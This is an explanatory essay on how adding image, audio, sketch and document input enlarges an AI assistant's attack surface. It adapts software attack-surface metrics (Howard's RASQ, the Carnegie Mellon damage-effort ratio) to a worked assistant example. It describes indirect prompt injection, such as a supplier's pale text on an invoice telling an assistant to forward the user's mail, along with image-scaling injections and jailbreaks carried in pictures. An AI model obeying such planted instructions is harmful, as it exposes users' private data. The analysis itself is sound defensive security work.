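# Measuring how each new type of input enlarges an AI system's attack surface

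## What does a new kind of input add to an AI system?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. An AI assistant is the product a company builds around the model, including a chat window, the servers behind it and, increasingly, tools that let the model search the web, read a mailbox or change a file. The first widely used assistants accepted only typed text, but current ones also accept photographs, sketches, speech, video and documents. Each kind of data that a system accepts is an input modality, and a model that accepts several is multimodal. A file is a container that may hold more than one modality, such as a PDF with both text and pictures.

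A new modality requires new software to receive the data, decode it and convert it into a form the model can use. That software will handle data from strangers, and the data will reach the model by a route that typed text never takes. Security researchers therefore tend to say that multimodal systems have a larger "attack surface", and in some sense they are plainly right. It is less clear how much larger it is and in what sense, and much depends on where along the route an attack takes effect.

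### One picture, from upload to action

Suppose a user photographs a supplier's invoice and asks an assistant to enter the total in a spreadsheet. The picture first has to reach the provider's servers. OpenAI's developer guide *Images and vision* lists three ways to send it: as a web address from which the server fetches the image, as data included in the request, or as a reference to a file the developer has already uploaded. The choice matters a little for security because whoever controls a web address also controls what the server fetches from it.

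An image arrives as a compressed file. A parser, conventional code that decodes a file format, unpacks it into a grid of pixels before the model receives anything. Programmers write parsers to follow a format's specification, but parsers can contain the same bugs as any other program.

The system next resizes large pictures, because they take more computation to process. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel picture, which comes to 35,344 patches (the small squares into which the system cuts an image) at its original detail. That is over the limit, so the system shrinks the picture to 2,500 patches. In an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a scanned A4 page shrinks from 1,075 by 1,520 pixels to 924 by 1,307 and then gains a strip of blank padding. The model therefore receives a different picture from the one the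 user saw. Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits exploited this difference by making images that reveal written instructions only when shrunk, as Daily Security Review reports in *Image-Scaling Prompt Injection Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Systems*. The attacker has to know the target's resizing method and output size, so an image made for one system may not work on another.

The resized picture then goes to an encoder, a network that turns an image or a sound into vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model processes. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the remaining steps as three functions:

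$$Z_i = E_i(X_i), \qquad Z_{joint} = f_{fuse}(Z_1, \dots, Z_n), \qquad Y = g(Z_{joint})$$

Here $X_i$ is the input in modality $i$, $E_i$ is the encoder for that modality, $f_{fuse}$ combines the encoders' results, and $g$ produces the output $Y$. In the simplest designs, $f_{fuse}$ places the picture's vectors beside those of the typed request in one long sequence. Each of these functions can fail. Developers often take encoders from earlier work on images alone, and Jain and colleagues point out that the assistant inherits those encoders' weaknesses. Tiny changes to pixels that fool an ordinary image classifier can also fool the assistant's encoder, and the error then passes to the later stages.

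The model now generates its answer. If the assistant has tools, part of that answer may be a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. In the invoice example, the software enters a number in the spreadsheet at this step.

### Speech, sketches and documents

Speech can reach a language model in two ways. In a cascaded system, a separate program converts the speech to text, and the model receives only the transcript. In a native multimodal system, an encoder passes the sound to the model as vectors. Images can be handled either way too. Researchers at NVIDIA cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models as marking a shift from the cascaded design to the native one. They then looked for attacks that contain no hidden text, since an image no longer has to be converted to text to affect the model.

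A cascade narrows what an attacker can deliver, because tone of voice and background noise can reach the model only through their effect on the transcript. But it also moves part of the weakness to the speech recognizer, which is itself a neural network. Attackers can target it with recordings that sound normal to a person but produce the wrong words. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) catalogs many attacks of this type.

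When a user draws a sketch inside the app, the attack surface depends on what the app sends to the server. If it sends only the pen strokes and the server draws the picture, an attacker controls the lines but cannot supply a compressed image file, so the image parser is not exposed. If the app sends a finished image, an attacker with a modified copy of the app can send any image, so the sketch feature exposes the same components as a picture upload. The encoder is equally exposed in both cases.

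A single PDF can add two kinds of input, because Anthropic converts each page into an image and supplies the page's extracted text alongside it. The extracted text may contain words that a person viewing the page cannot see. According to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude*, the system handles PDFs of up to 100 pages as both text and visuals, and those of 101 to 1,000 pages as text only, so only the shorter PDFs open a visual route into the system.

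### Where the boundary lies

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the usual definition of *attack surface*: "the set of points on the boundary of a system" at which an attacker could get in, cause an effect or extract data. Because the definition covers extracting data, it includes outputs as well as inputs, so the tool call that writes to the spreadsheet is as much a part of the surface as the upload form.

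The definition doesn't specify where to draw the boundary. An image parser is one of the most exposed parts of the whole product, but it lies outside the model, whose surface consists of the vectors that go in and the text that comes out. Two people can therefore disagree about how much a new modality adds because one has the model in mind and the other the product. Software engineers have developed formal metrics to weigh the points that the definition only lists.

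### Three attackers

The invoice can serve three quite different attacks.

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. The user might put the request into a picture instead of typing it, hoping that the model's training to refuse does not carry over to images. To succeed, the attack must get past both that training and any filter on the output. Jain and colleagues describe the attacker's task as maximizing the probability of harmful content in the output while keeping the change to each input below a fixed size. The size limit comes from older research on images that had to look normal to a human observer. It matters less in a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker and does not need to hide the change from anyone.

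In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. A third party places instructions in content that the model reads on the user's behalf: the supplier, say, prints a line in very pale type telling the assistant to forward the user's recent mail. The attacker gains the use of whatever permissions the user has given the assistant. What fails is the separation between the user's request and the material the request is about, and that separation is weak to begin with. A database can tell a command from a value. In a language model, the developer's instructions, the user's message and a retrieved document all arrive in one stream with no enforced boundary between them, as Respan explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026). (Respan sells security tests for AI agents. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit that publishes security guidance.)

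The third attack uses a malformed file to trigger a bug in the parser, regardless of what the picture shows. The attacker may be anyone who can get the file decoded, whether the user or the supplier. A mild bug crashes the service, while a severe one lets the attacker run code on the server and perhaps reach the model itself. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* includes the theft of a model's parameters, the learned numbers that make it up, by an intruder with access to the memory or storage of a live system. Because the parser is ordinary code, training the model to refuse more requests doesn't help, but a programmer can fix the bug. Nobody has yet found a comparable fix for prompt injection.

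### Images, audio and video in the OWASP list

OWASP also maintains the best-known ranking of such risks, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, and issued the current edition on August 3, 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection is still ranked first. According to Respan, the entry defines it as input that alters a model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend, and lists images, audio and video as possible carriers, along with typed text, retrieved pages, tool output and stored memory. OWASP distinguishes direct injection, by the user or someone with the user's access, from indirect injection, which arrives through outside content. It counts jailbreaking as direct injection. A figure for "prompt injection" as OWASP defines it may therefore include both attacks by users and attacks against them.

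OWASP was warning about prompts embedded in images before 2026, according to SC Media, although Respan presents instructions inside image and audio files as an addition of that year. The new edition of OWASP's list therefore expanded an existing warning. OWASP decided against a separate category for these attacks because it believed thin new categories would fragment the list.

Invicti, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), calls injection through images, audio or video "mostly undefended". Invicti sells security testing, and the evidence behind OWASP's ranking does not settle whether the claim is true. A vote among practitioners determines three quarters of the ranking. The other quarter is based on 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because security teams fight injection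 hard, so few successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or victims failed to notice them. The ranking also treats prompt injection as a single category, so it does not distinguish attacks through images from attacks through text.

### Success rates and attempt budgets

Because incident data is scarce, researchers attack systems themselves. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed or of attacker goals that are achieved. Wen and colleagues call it a pivotal metric and note that methods of calculating it vary. An attack with a manipulated recording may count as a success when the system produces the wrong output the attacker wanted, while a jailbreak succeeds when an answer gets past the safety rules. The number of tries also varies, because a jailbreaker reads each answer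 and decides whether to try again. The maximum number of tries allowed for each goal is called the attempt budget.

Attack success rate can be correctly counted by attempt or by goal, and the two counts can give very different figures for the same test. For example, a tester might have 50 goals, each a specific thing the model should refuse, and make ten attempts at each, for a total of 500. If 20 attempts succeed, spread over 15 of the goals, the attack success rate is 4% by attempt (20 out of 500) and 30% by goal (15 out of 50).

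When success is counted by goal, the result depends heavily on how many attempts each goal gets. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p$ at 4%, that is about 34% for ten attempts and 98% for a hundred. In practice, attacks achieve some goals on the first attempt and others never, so the success rate usually rises more slowly as attempts are added. Even so, readers can't tell whether images are worse than text by comparing image attacks given a hundred attempts per goal with text attacks given only ten.

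### What "a larger attack surface" can mean

A claim that a new input enlarged the attack surface may mean that attackers have more ways in, that an attack is more likely to succeed, or that a successful attack does more harm. Each of these can change without the others.

Jain and colleagues use "expanded attack surface" mainly to mean additional routes of attack, with threats arising both in the processing of each modality and in the interplay between modalities. Their survey covers 65 attack and vulnerability studies in detail, of which 58 involve images or video and nine involve audio. Those counts reflect where researchers have looked and would be a poor guide to which input is more dangerous. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, a survey on Google's research site, makes the stronger claim that multimodal models inherit the vulnerabilities of all their modalities and that the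 threat "amplifies". Inherited vulnerabilities are also additional routes, but showing that the threat amplifies requires evidence about likelihood or harm, because a new route may not let an attacker achieve anything new. If a determined user can already get every forbidden answer by typing, adding image input gives that user a second way to get the same answers.

Harm depends largely on what else the assistant can do. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026) describes a check that the programmer Simon Willison devised and the 2026 OWASP edition recommends. Under this check, an agent is in danger when it can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Image input contributes only to the second condition. The supplier's pale line of text produces a strange answer in a chatbot with no tools or private data, but with the same chance of success it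 can expose the user's correspondence in an assistant connected to a mailbox. A parser flaw can bypass this check, because an attacker who runs code on the server may not need the assistant's tools.

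## How did software engineers measure attack surface?

Michael Howard, a security program manager at Microsoft, made an early attempt to weigh the points of an attack surface. His group was finishing Windows Server 2003 and wanted to know how much more secure a new release was than the one already on sale, but the academics they asked could not say how to define this. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, Howard (2003) settled for measuring how many features a system offers for attack, whether or not any of them has a flaw, which is a narrower question.

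To decide what to count, the group went through old vulnerabilities and noted which kind of feature each attack had used. That gave 17 "attack vectors" for Windows, such as open sockets (addresses at which a program listens for network connections), services that start with the machine, guest accounts, and files that anyone may alter. Each instance of a vector has a weight $w$, and the Relative Attack Surface Quotient (RASQ) is the sum over every vector $v$ and each of its $n_v$ instances on a running machine:

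$$RASQ=\sum_{v}\sum_{i=1}^{n_v} w(v_i)$$

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing extended the list to 20 by adding three technologies that let the browser and the mail program run code from a web page or an email. Each item on the list has a weight, based on expert judgment of how serious the threat was. An open socket has a weight of 1.0. A named pipe, a channel between programs that outsiders generally cannot reach over the internet, has a weight of 0.8. A service adds 0.4 for being installed, 0.8 more if it runs by default and 0.9 more if it runs with administrator rights, so a single service can add 2.1.

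### The cost of adding a web server

Howard's group scored some versions of Windows both with and without IIS, Microsoft's web server. The difference is an early measurement of what one added feature costs. These are Howard's original scores, which use 17 vectors:

| Version of Windows | Without IIS | With IIS | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NT 4.0 | 316.9 | 597.9 | 281.0 (89%) |
| Server 2003 | 173.9 | 188.8 | 14.9 (9%) |

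The two installations differed greatly in which features were on by default. Howard explains in a later article, *Attack Surface* (2004), that a newly installed IIS on Server 2003 served only static files. Administrators had to opt in to anything that ran code to build a page. Several of the vectors are counts of such features: dynamic pages, active web handlers, request filters and directories from which the server will run scripts. NT 4.0 users got IIS by installing the Option Pack, a bundle that included other server programs, so IIS may not account for all 281 points.

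The score also did not reflect one of the improvements. In older versions of IIS, request filters always ran under the powerful System account, while in IIS 6.0 they ran by default under a weaker one. A filter's weight in RASQ is 1.0 in either case.

Howard and colleagues compared the scores with the history of Code Red and Nimda, two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) that spread in 2001. NT 4.0 machines with IIS were at far greater risk from the worms than those without it. Windows 2000 came with IIS already running, and many users whose machines were infected, including one of the paper's authors, did not know they had a web server. Many of the attacks on IIS in those years used features that few installations needed, according to ITPro Today's *Reducing Your Company's Attack Surface*.

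The researchers then followed Microsoft's security checklists, disabling services, deleting unnecessary accounts and tightening permissions. The score across all 20 vectors fell from 598.3 to 395.4 for NT 4.0 with IIS and from 342.2 to 305.1 for Windows 2000. The Code Red worm did not infect machines locked down in this way.

These scores change in the right direction, but the totals do not rank the systems by their exposure to the worm. A locked-down NT 4.0 machine, which was safe from Code Red, scored 395.4, higher than the 342.2 of a default Windows 2000 machine, which was vulnerable. The comparison is also retrospective, since the worms had spread two years before Howard published the scores and his group had chosen its vectors by studying past attacks.

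### Warnings against a single total

At the launch of Windows Server 2003, Microsoft CEO Steve Ballmer said it had "60 percent less attack surface area by default" than an early edition of NT 4.0. Coffee (2003), in *Lets Get Below the Surface of IT Measurements*, asked what the target was and what attacks the figure assumed. Configuration alone makes a large difference. By Howard's figures, which are for a later edition of NT 4.0, Server 2003 scored 45% lower than NT 4.0 when neither system had IIS and 68% lower when both had it.

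Howard and colleagues warned against reading much into the total, because it adds together things with different units. With equal weights, a machine with ten open sockets and no guest-writable folders would tie with one that has ten such folders and no open sockets, although an attacker would approach each differently. They preferred to compare only closely related systems, one attack vector at a time. They wrote that comparing Windows with Linux would be "a big mistake", because attackers use different features of each and the threats differ. They added that switching features off lowers the score only for as long as owners leave them off.

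A developer could also lower the score without removing anything. Howard pointed out that routing several functions through one counted point would skew the figures. A single upload button that accepts dozens of file formats would have this effect.

By 2004 he was recommending plain weekly counts during development. In his example, a product goes from one UDP port (a type of network opening) to two within a month, and from two services to three. It also gains a user account that turns out to have administrator rights. Engineers can question each change, such as why the new port is open by default, without calculating a total.

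### Damage and effort

A list of attack vectors drawn from the history of Windows is of little use for a mail server and of no use for a type of program that nobody has attacked yet. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) replaced the list with a procedure that starts from the program's code. The Carnegie Mellon University group included Jeannette Wing, a co-author of the Windows paper.

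The first step is to list the resources an attacker could use. Most are methods, which are the functions that make up a program. A method is an entry point if it receives data from outside, directly or through another method, and an exit point if it sends data out. The attacker also needs channels, such as network sockets, to connect to the system. The last kind of resource is untrusted data items, which are files, cookies and other stored data that both the attacker and the system can reach. An attacker might alter a configuration file and wait for the program to read it.

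Each resource then receives a damage-effort ratio, which is the harm an attacker could do through it divided by the work needed to gain access to it. For a method, the damage estimate depends on the privileges it runs with, because an attacker who takes over the method gains them. For a channel, it depends on the protocol, and for a data item, on the type. Effort depends on the access rights the attacker must first acquire, not on the skill or time needed to find and exploit a bug.

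If $M$ is the set of entry and exit points, $C$ the channels, $I$ the untrusted data items and $r$ the damage-effort ratio, the measurement consists of three separate sums:

$$\left\langle \sum_{m \in M} r(m),\ \sum_{c \in C} r(c),\ \sum_{d \in I} r(d) \right\rangle$$

Keeping the sums separate avoids adding sockets to files. It also means that one system can be better on one sum and worse on another, in which case neither is better overall.

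### Two mail servers compared

Manadhata and colleagues tried the procedure on Courier and Cyrus, two open-source mail servers with about 33,000 and 34,000 lines of relevant code. They gave a method 5 for damage if it ran as root, the Unix account that can do anything, and 3 if it ran as an ordinary logged-in user. For effort they gave 1 if an attacker could reach the method without logging in and 3 if the attacker had to log in first. Courier's methods then contribute as follows:

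| Method runs as | Attacker must log in? | Entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | No | 56 | 5/1 | 280.00 |
| Root | Yes | 31 | 5/3 | 51.67 |
| Ordinary user | Yes | 142 | 3/3 | 142.00 |

Methods that run as root before anyone has logged in make up about a quarter of the entry and exit points but contribute more than half of the score.

The contributions add up to 473.67, but the published total is 522.00. Elsewhere the paper lists 239 entry and exit points for Courier, ten more than in its table, so one row of the table probably contains a misprint or a miscount. The comparison with Cyrus has the same result with either total.

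Courier has two network sockets that anyone can reach, each with a ratio of 1, and one local socket with a ratio of 1/4, so its channels total 2.25. It has 74 data items that only root can access, 13 open to logged-in users and 53 open to everyone, with each file counted twice, once for reading and once for writing. Dividing these counts by efforts of 5, 3 and 1 respectively and adding the results gives a data total of 72.13.

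Courier's published result is therefore (522.00, 2.25, 72.13), and Cyrus's is (383.60, 3.25, 66.50). Cyrus does better on methods, partly because none of its methods run as root, and slightly better on data. It does worse on channels because it opens an extra network port through which users can edit their mail filters. That port adds 1.00 to Cyrus's channel score, almost a third of the total.

The researchers recommended Cyrus for an administrator who worries most about intruders gaining higher privileges, and Courier for one who worries about open channels. Their scores are minimums because they had no tool that could trace every indirect entry point, and they found channels and files by watching the programs run, which can miss some.

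### Three versions of an SAP service

Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing later measured how the score changes as a product gains features. In *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, they analyzed three successive versions of a service from the business software company SAP. All the code ran with the same privileges, so they estimated damage from the source of a method's data instead. Each parameter supplied by the caller counted 35, each read from stored data 18, and each input from another system 1. For effort, a method in a public interface counted 1 and one that only SAP's own components could call counted 18. Dividing damage by effort, a method with two parameters and three inputs from other systems scores 73 if it is public and about 4 if it is internal.

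| Version | Public entry and exit points | Internal entry and exit points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 0 | 4,649.00 |
| 2 | 67 | 0 | 4,687.00 |
| 3 | 71 | 4 | 5,298.44 |

New features raised the score by 0.8% in the second version and by 13% in the third. A simple count of entry and exit points would have risen by 6% and 12%. The score rose in the third version even though the developers also made a public interface internal, which by itself would have lowered it.

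The second version's score could only go up, because it kept all the methods of the first and every term in the sum is positive. The metric therefore cannot show whether a new feature enlarges the attack surface, since the score rises for any feature that adds entry points and removes none. It can help show how large the increase is, and developers can use the measurement tool to see the effect of a planned feature before they build it. But the size of the increase depends on the weights. SAP's security staff rated the severity of possible attacks, and those ratings were converted into the values 1, 18 and 35 using a spacing from an earlier analysis of two file-transfer servers.

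### How much the weights matter

Using their original weights, Manadhata and colleagues reported method scores of 312.99 for ProFTPD and 392.33 for Wu-FTPD, both file-transfer servers. They then varied the gap between adjacent privilege levels and between adjacent access levels from 1 to 20, keeping the levels in the same order.

With a distance of 2 between privilege levels and 17 between access levels, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6, so ProFTPD still looked safer. With a distance of 17 between privilege levels and 6 between access levels, the scores were 1,785.3 and 1,672.1, which reversed the ranking. ProFTPD runs some of its methods under a special account that ranks between root and an ordinary user, and the damage value of that account rose from 5 to 20. Much of Wu-FTPD runs with the privileges of an ordinary user, whose value stayed at 3. Two experts who agreed on which privileges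 are more dangerous could therefore still disagree about which server to install if they chose different distances.

The ranking of the mail servers was more stable. Courier scored higher than Cyrus on methods under almost every combination because it has many more entry and exit points. The metric is therefore most dependable when simply counting those points would give the same answer.

For other cases, the recommended difference between privilege levels was medium, from 3 to 14, so that both privileges and access rights influence the result. This sensibly keeps one factor from dominating the other, but it isn't evidence that weights in this range match the harm attackers do. The SAP project used the midpoint, 8.5, for a very different kind of software.

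### Twenty administrators and 110 bulletins

Manadhata and colleagues also surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators, 15 of whom worked at universities, to seek outside support for their assumptions. Most agreed that methods (95%), channels (95%) and data (85%) were the right things to measure, and 70% agreed that the damage-effort ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource.

Support was weaker for two details. Only 45% agreed that a channel's protocol indicates potential damage, and the same share agreed that a data item's type does. Those who objected said the harm depends on the code that processes the data, so a file and a cookie are equally attractive to an attacker. If they are right, a label such as "image" or "audio" is little help in judging risk unless one also knows which program will decode the file.

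The second test used 110 Microsoft security bulletins from January 2004 to February 2006, which yielded 202 observations because many bulletins covered several flaws or several versions of Windows. All 202 involved a method, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. In a regression, flaws in methods with higher privileges tended to have higher severity ratings (coefficient 0.948), and flaws requiring greater access rights tended to have lower ones (−0.584). Both results were statistically significant. ActiveX, HTML and .doc files also each differed from the other file formats, which is some evidence against the view of the administrators who thought type irrelevant.

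This supports using damage and effort in the ratio, though less strongly than it may seem, because Microsoft bases its severity ratings on a flaw's impact and the difficulty of exploiting it, which are close to damage and effort by definition. The bulletins also cover only flaws that someone had already found, so the data cannot show whether programs with higher scores have more flaws.

The Sasser worm of 2004 is better evidence for reducing exposure. It exploited a bug in a Windows interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and XP. Before the attack, Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators in Server 2003, and the worm did not affect that version. This is still a single case, and it supports closing off an entry point more than it supports any particular formula for scoring one.

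### Six meanings of one term

While these metrics developed, many works used the term "attack surface" without defining it. Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Surface Definitions*, examined 644 works that mention attack surfaces and found that 459 (71%) neither defined the term nor cited a definition. Another 48 offered their own definitions. More than half of the 644 discussed attack surfaces only in theory, not as applied to a particular system or network.

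The reviewers sorted the definitions that other works had cited into six groups. The first concerns the program's methods, channels and data, as in the Carnegie Mellon work, and the second concerns the paths that data and control take through a program. The third lists attackable features, as Howard did, and the fourth covers every way an adversary could do damage. The fifth equates the attack surface with the defenses, such as firewalls. The sixth counts only vulnerabilities an attacker can reach, so under that definition a system without vulnerabilities has no attack surface.

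If a company adds an image parser with no vulnerabilities to its product, the attack surface grows under a definition based on features but not under one based on reachable vulnerabilities. Theisen and colleagues treat the definition by Howard, Pincus and Wing as the standard one, but advise writers to choose whichever definition suits their field and to state it.

Even researchers who agree on a definition may count different things. In *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli studied 1,444 public records, 810 from CVE, a list of known vulnerabilities, and 634 from CWE, a catalog of the types of weakness behind them. They identified 254 components of attack surfaces that were new to the literature, and found that earlier work had covered on average only 6.7% of their code-level components. Some of that gap reflects how finely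 they divided the categories, but it still suggests that a fixed list like Howard's 20 vectors leaves out a great deal.

### Predicting where the flaws are

Moshtari and colleagues overstate the results of the Windows and mail-server work when they write that earlier studies show applications with smaller attack surfaces to be less vulnerable. Manadhata and colleagues said they had not validated their scores for particular systems, and they left a comparison with real attacks for future work. Later researchers have made more progress on the narrower problem of predicting where in a single program the vulnerabilities lie.

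One approach uses crash reports. When a program crashes, it can record a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running at the time. Outside activity can reach and disrupt the code in these traces, so researchers use that code to approximate the attack surface. In the Firefox browser, the 8.4% of files that appeared in crash traces contained 72.1% of the known vulnerabilities. A prediction model that combined the traces with other information, such as how often programmers had changed each file, caught about 80% of the vulnerable files. Only 4% of the files it flagged were vulnerable, so the model can help a team decide which code to review first but is much too imprecise to quantify the risk of a new feature. The method also needs crash reports from real use, which a feature does not have before its release.

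Another approach uses a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. Theisen and colleagues report that Munaiah and Meneely used call graphs to measure how far vulnerabilities lie from a program's entry points, and found them close to the surface. A version of the metric based on random walks, which follow randomly chosen calls through the graph, was applied to Wireshark, a tool for analyzing network traffic, and FFmpeg, a library that decodes audio and video. A product needs a parser like FFmpeg before it can accept video. According to CPS-VO's progress report *Attack Surface and Defense-in-Depth Metrics* (2015), the scores improved when programmers fixed a vulnerability and got worse when they introduced one. The report gives no figures, and a score that changes correctly after a known fix or mistake may still be poor at finding unknown flaws.

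*Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* (2025) returns to the damage-effort ratio but replaces expert weights with data from vulnerability databases. A scanning tool first searches the source code for suspected flaws and matches each to a weakness type in CWE. The damage value is the scanner's severity rating multiplied by a score for the weakness's usual consequences. The effort value is based on how complex an attack is and whether the attacker must log in, averaged over five related CVE entries. The final score is the sum of the ratios, divided by 300, which is the ratio for a single worst-case flaw.

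In one experiment, a small test program with 14 planted weakness types scored higher than a version in which the researchers had fixed all but two. That result was almost guaranteed, because the score is built from the weaknesses the scanner detects. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, a program with weaknesses from MITRE's list of the most dangerous types scored lower than one with weaknesses from outside the list. They attribute this partly to the effort values and partly to gaps in the CVE data. The algorithm also counts each type of weakness only once, however often it occurs. This may help explain why a 250-line test program scored about 0.04, while a database with about 356,000 lines of code and more than 340 detected issues scored 0.021.

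The 2025 score uses the same ratio as the Carnegie Mellon metric but covers only flaws that a scanner can already recognize, whereas Manadhata and colleagues counted every exposed method, assuming that any of them might contain an undiscovered flaw. The 2025 paper did not test whether programs with high scores went on to have more vulnerabilities.

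## Can the software metric be applied to images, sound and files?

The damage-effort ratio carries over to an AI assistant fairly easily. An assistant also has code that receives data, people who can supply that data, and privileges an attacker would want. The resulting score is useful for comparing ways of adding an input and for seeing which defense helps with which input. It is a poor estimate of risk because every input goes to the same model, which can become safer or more dangerous while the list of entry points stays the same.

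### Translating the terms

*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) divides the entry points of the Carnegie Mellon metric into direct ones, which receive data from outside the program, and indirect ones, which get it from another part of the program. An assistant's image parser is a direct entry point, and the encoder and model behind it are indirect ones. The code that receives a web page or the result of a tool call is also a direct entry point, even though the user didn't type or upload anything. Tool calls are exit points. Shared documents and saved memories are untrusted data items.

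To score a new input, an engineer must find out which code receives the data, who can supply it, what privileges that code has, and which tools the model can use after reading it. Working out who can supply the data takes some care. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, distinguishes an outsider who sends prompts to an agent from a "malicious content provider", such as the dishonest supplier with the invoice, who may never use the agent. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents, defines an attack surface as an interface through which an adversary can influence an agent "under a given access assumption". By that definition, the same upload form can be one attack surface for a registered user and another for a stranger whose file the user passes on.

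### A worked example

Suppose an assistant can read its user's email and send messages, and it takes input from typed text and web pages. A route scores 5 for damage if an attacker could use it to take actions or run code, 3 if it gives access only to private data, and 1 if it allows neither. It scores 1 for effort if any outsider can supply the data and 3 if only a logged-in user can. These illustrative values resemble the ones for the mail servers, but they aren't based on data about attacks against assistants.

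The example counts each parser and each route into the model as one entry point, and treats the encoder as part of the model. It covers only the first of the metric's three sums, leaving out channels and stored data. Every route starts with a damage value of 5, because the model can send messages and a hijacked parser can run code on the server.

| Input | Who can supply the data | Entry points | Calculation | Score |
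|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | Logged-in user | Model | 5/3 | 1.67 |
| Web text | Anyone | Model | 5/1 | 5.00 |
| Image upload | Logged-in user | One parser, model | 2 × 5/3 | +3.33 |
| Images on web pages | Anyone | One parser, model | 2 × 5/1 | +10.00 |
| Sketch canvas | Logged-in user | Model | 5/3 | +1.67 |
| Microphone | Anyone within earshot | Model | 5/1 | +5.00 |
| Document upload | Logged-in user | Three parsers, model | 4 × 5/3 | +6.67 |

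The text-only assistant scores 6.67, and all five additions raise the score to 33.33. The baseline omits the web page parser that every version of this assistant has, so the increases are more meaningful than the fivefold ratio.

Small design choices affect the scores. The sketch canvas scores low because the app sends only pen strokes, which need no file parser. The microphone row assumes that the app sends uncompressed sound. If the server had to decode a compressed recording, a bystander could still influence only the sound, but a user with a modified app could send a malformed file, so the decoder would add another 5/3.

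### Removing tools and confining parsers

The table below repeats the calculation under four changes. With the tools removed, the assistant still receives web pages but cannot act or read private data, so damage through the model falls to 1. With the parsers sandboxed, each one runs in an isolated process from which an attacker can reach nothing else of value, so damage through a parser also falls to 1. The last two columns keep the original damage values and change the effort for a logged-in user from 3 to 1 or 6. Small differences in the totals are due to rounding.

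| Input | Original values | Tools removed | Parsers sandboxed | Login effort 1 | Login effort 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed and web text | 6.67 | 1.33 | 6.67 | 10.00 | 5.83 |
| Image upload | 3.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 1.67 |
| Images on web pages | 10.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Sketch canvas | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 5.00 | 0.83 |
| Microphone | 5.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
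| Document upload | 6.67 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 20.00 | 3.33 |
| Total | 33.33 | 16.00 | 24.00 | 60.00 | 26.67 |

Removing the tools cuts the microphone's score by 80% but document upload's by only 20%, because most of the document upload score comes from parsers. Sandboxing cuts the document upload score by 60% and does not change the microphone's. The table makes it hard to overlook an input that a planned defense does not cover, although an engineer could have guessed these results without it.

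With both defenses in place, every damage value falls from 5 to 1 and the total falls to 6.67. An assistant with all five extra inputs then scores the same as the text-only assistant that can send mail.

The ranking of the inputs depends on the weights. Document upload adds 20 divided by the login effort, while images on web pages always add 10. Document upload therefore adds the most of any input if the login effort is below 2, and less than even the microphone if it is above 4. The metric gives engineers no way to determine which of these values is right.

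### Who can supply the data

An uploaded picture and a picture on a web page may be the same file, pass through the same parser and reach the same model. In the example, the upload adds 3.33 to the attack surface and the web page adds 10, entirely because of who can supply the picture. Replacing image upload with a sketch canvas, which removes the parser, lowers the total by only 1.67. The factor of three between the two pictures is an assumption, so the example illustrates the importance of access without proving it.

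*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a risk assessment of assistants built on Google's Gemini, offers some support. In its scenarios, attackers reached a victim through an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. The researchers gave most of the attacks the same likelihood rating, because anyone who knew the victim's email address could send any of the three. They rated impact by what each attack achieved. However, all three can deliver plain text, so the comparison is of little use for judging images or sound.

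How much a login requirement hinders an attacker depends on the attack. Someone who wants to exploit a parser bug on a free public service can open an account, so the login effort is close to 1 and the number of parsers matters most. An attacker who wants to read another person's mail gains nothing from their own account. They have to get content into the victim's session, which they can do through web pages, email or background sound.

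An uploaded file can contain content that the user didn't write, such as a supplier's invoice uploaded by a logged-in user. If the effort value is based on the supplier, image upload scores as high as images on web pages. If it is based on the user, the score leaves out the risk of indirect injection. A middle value may be fairest, since the supplier needs the user's cooperation, but the original metric counts only access rights and has no term for cooperation.

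Almost anyone can supply data to a browser agent, which operates a web browser for its user. OpenAI calls the range of places where its Atlas agent may encounter untrusted instructions "effectively unbounded", and lists attachments, calendar invitations, forums and arbitrary web pages. A tally of entry points would count all those web pages as one entry point.

### One model behind every input

With all five inputs added, the worked example counts the model seven times, once for each route. The original metric counts each method only once, because it sums over a set. Under that rule, the text-only assistant scores 5, because outsiders can already reach the model through web text. Adding a sketch canvas or a microphone doesn't change the score, image upload adds only its parser, and all five inputs together bring the total to 15 instead of 33.33.

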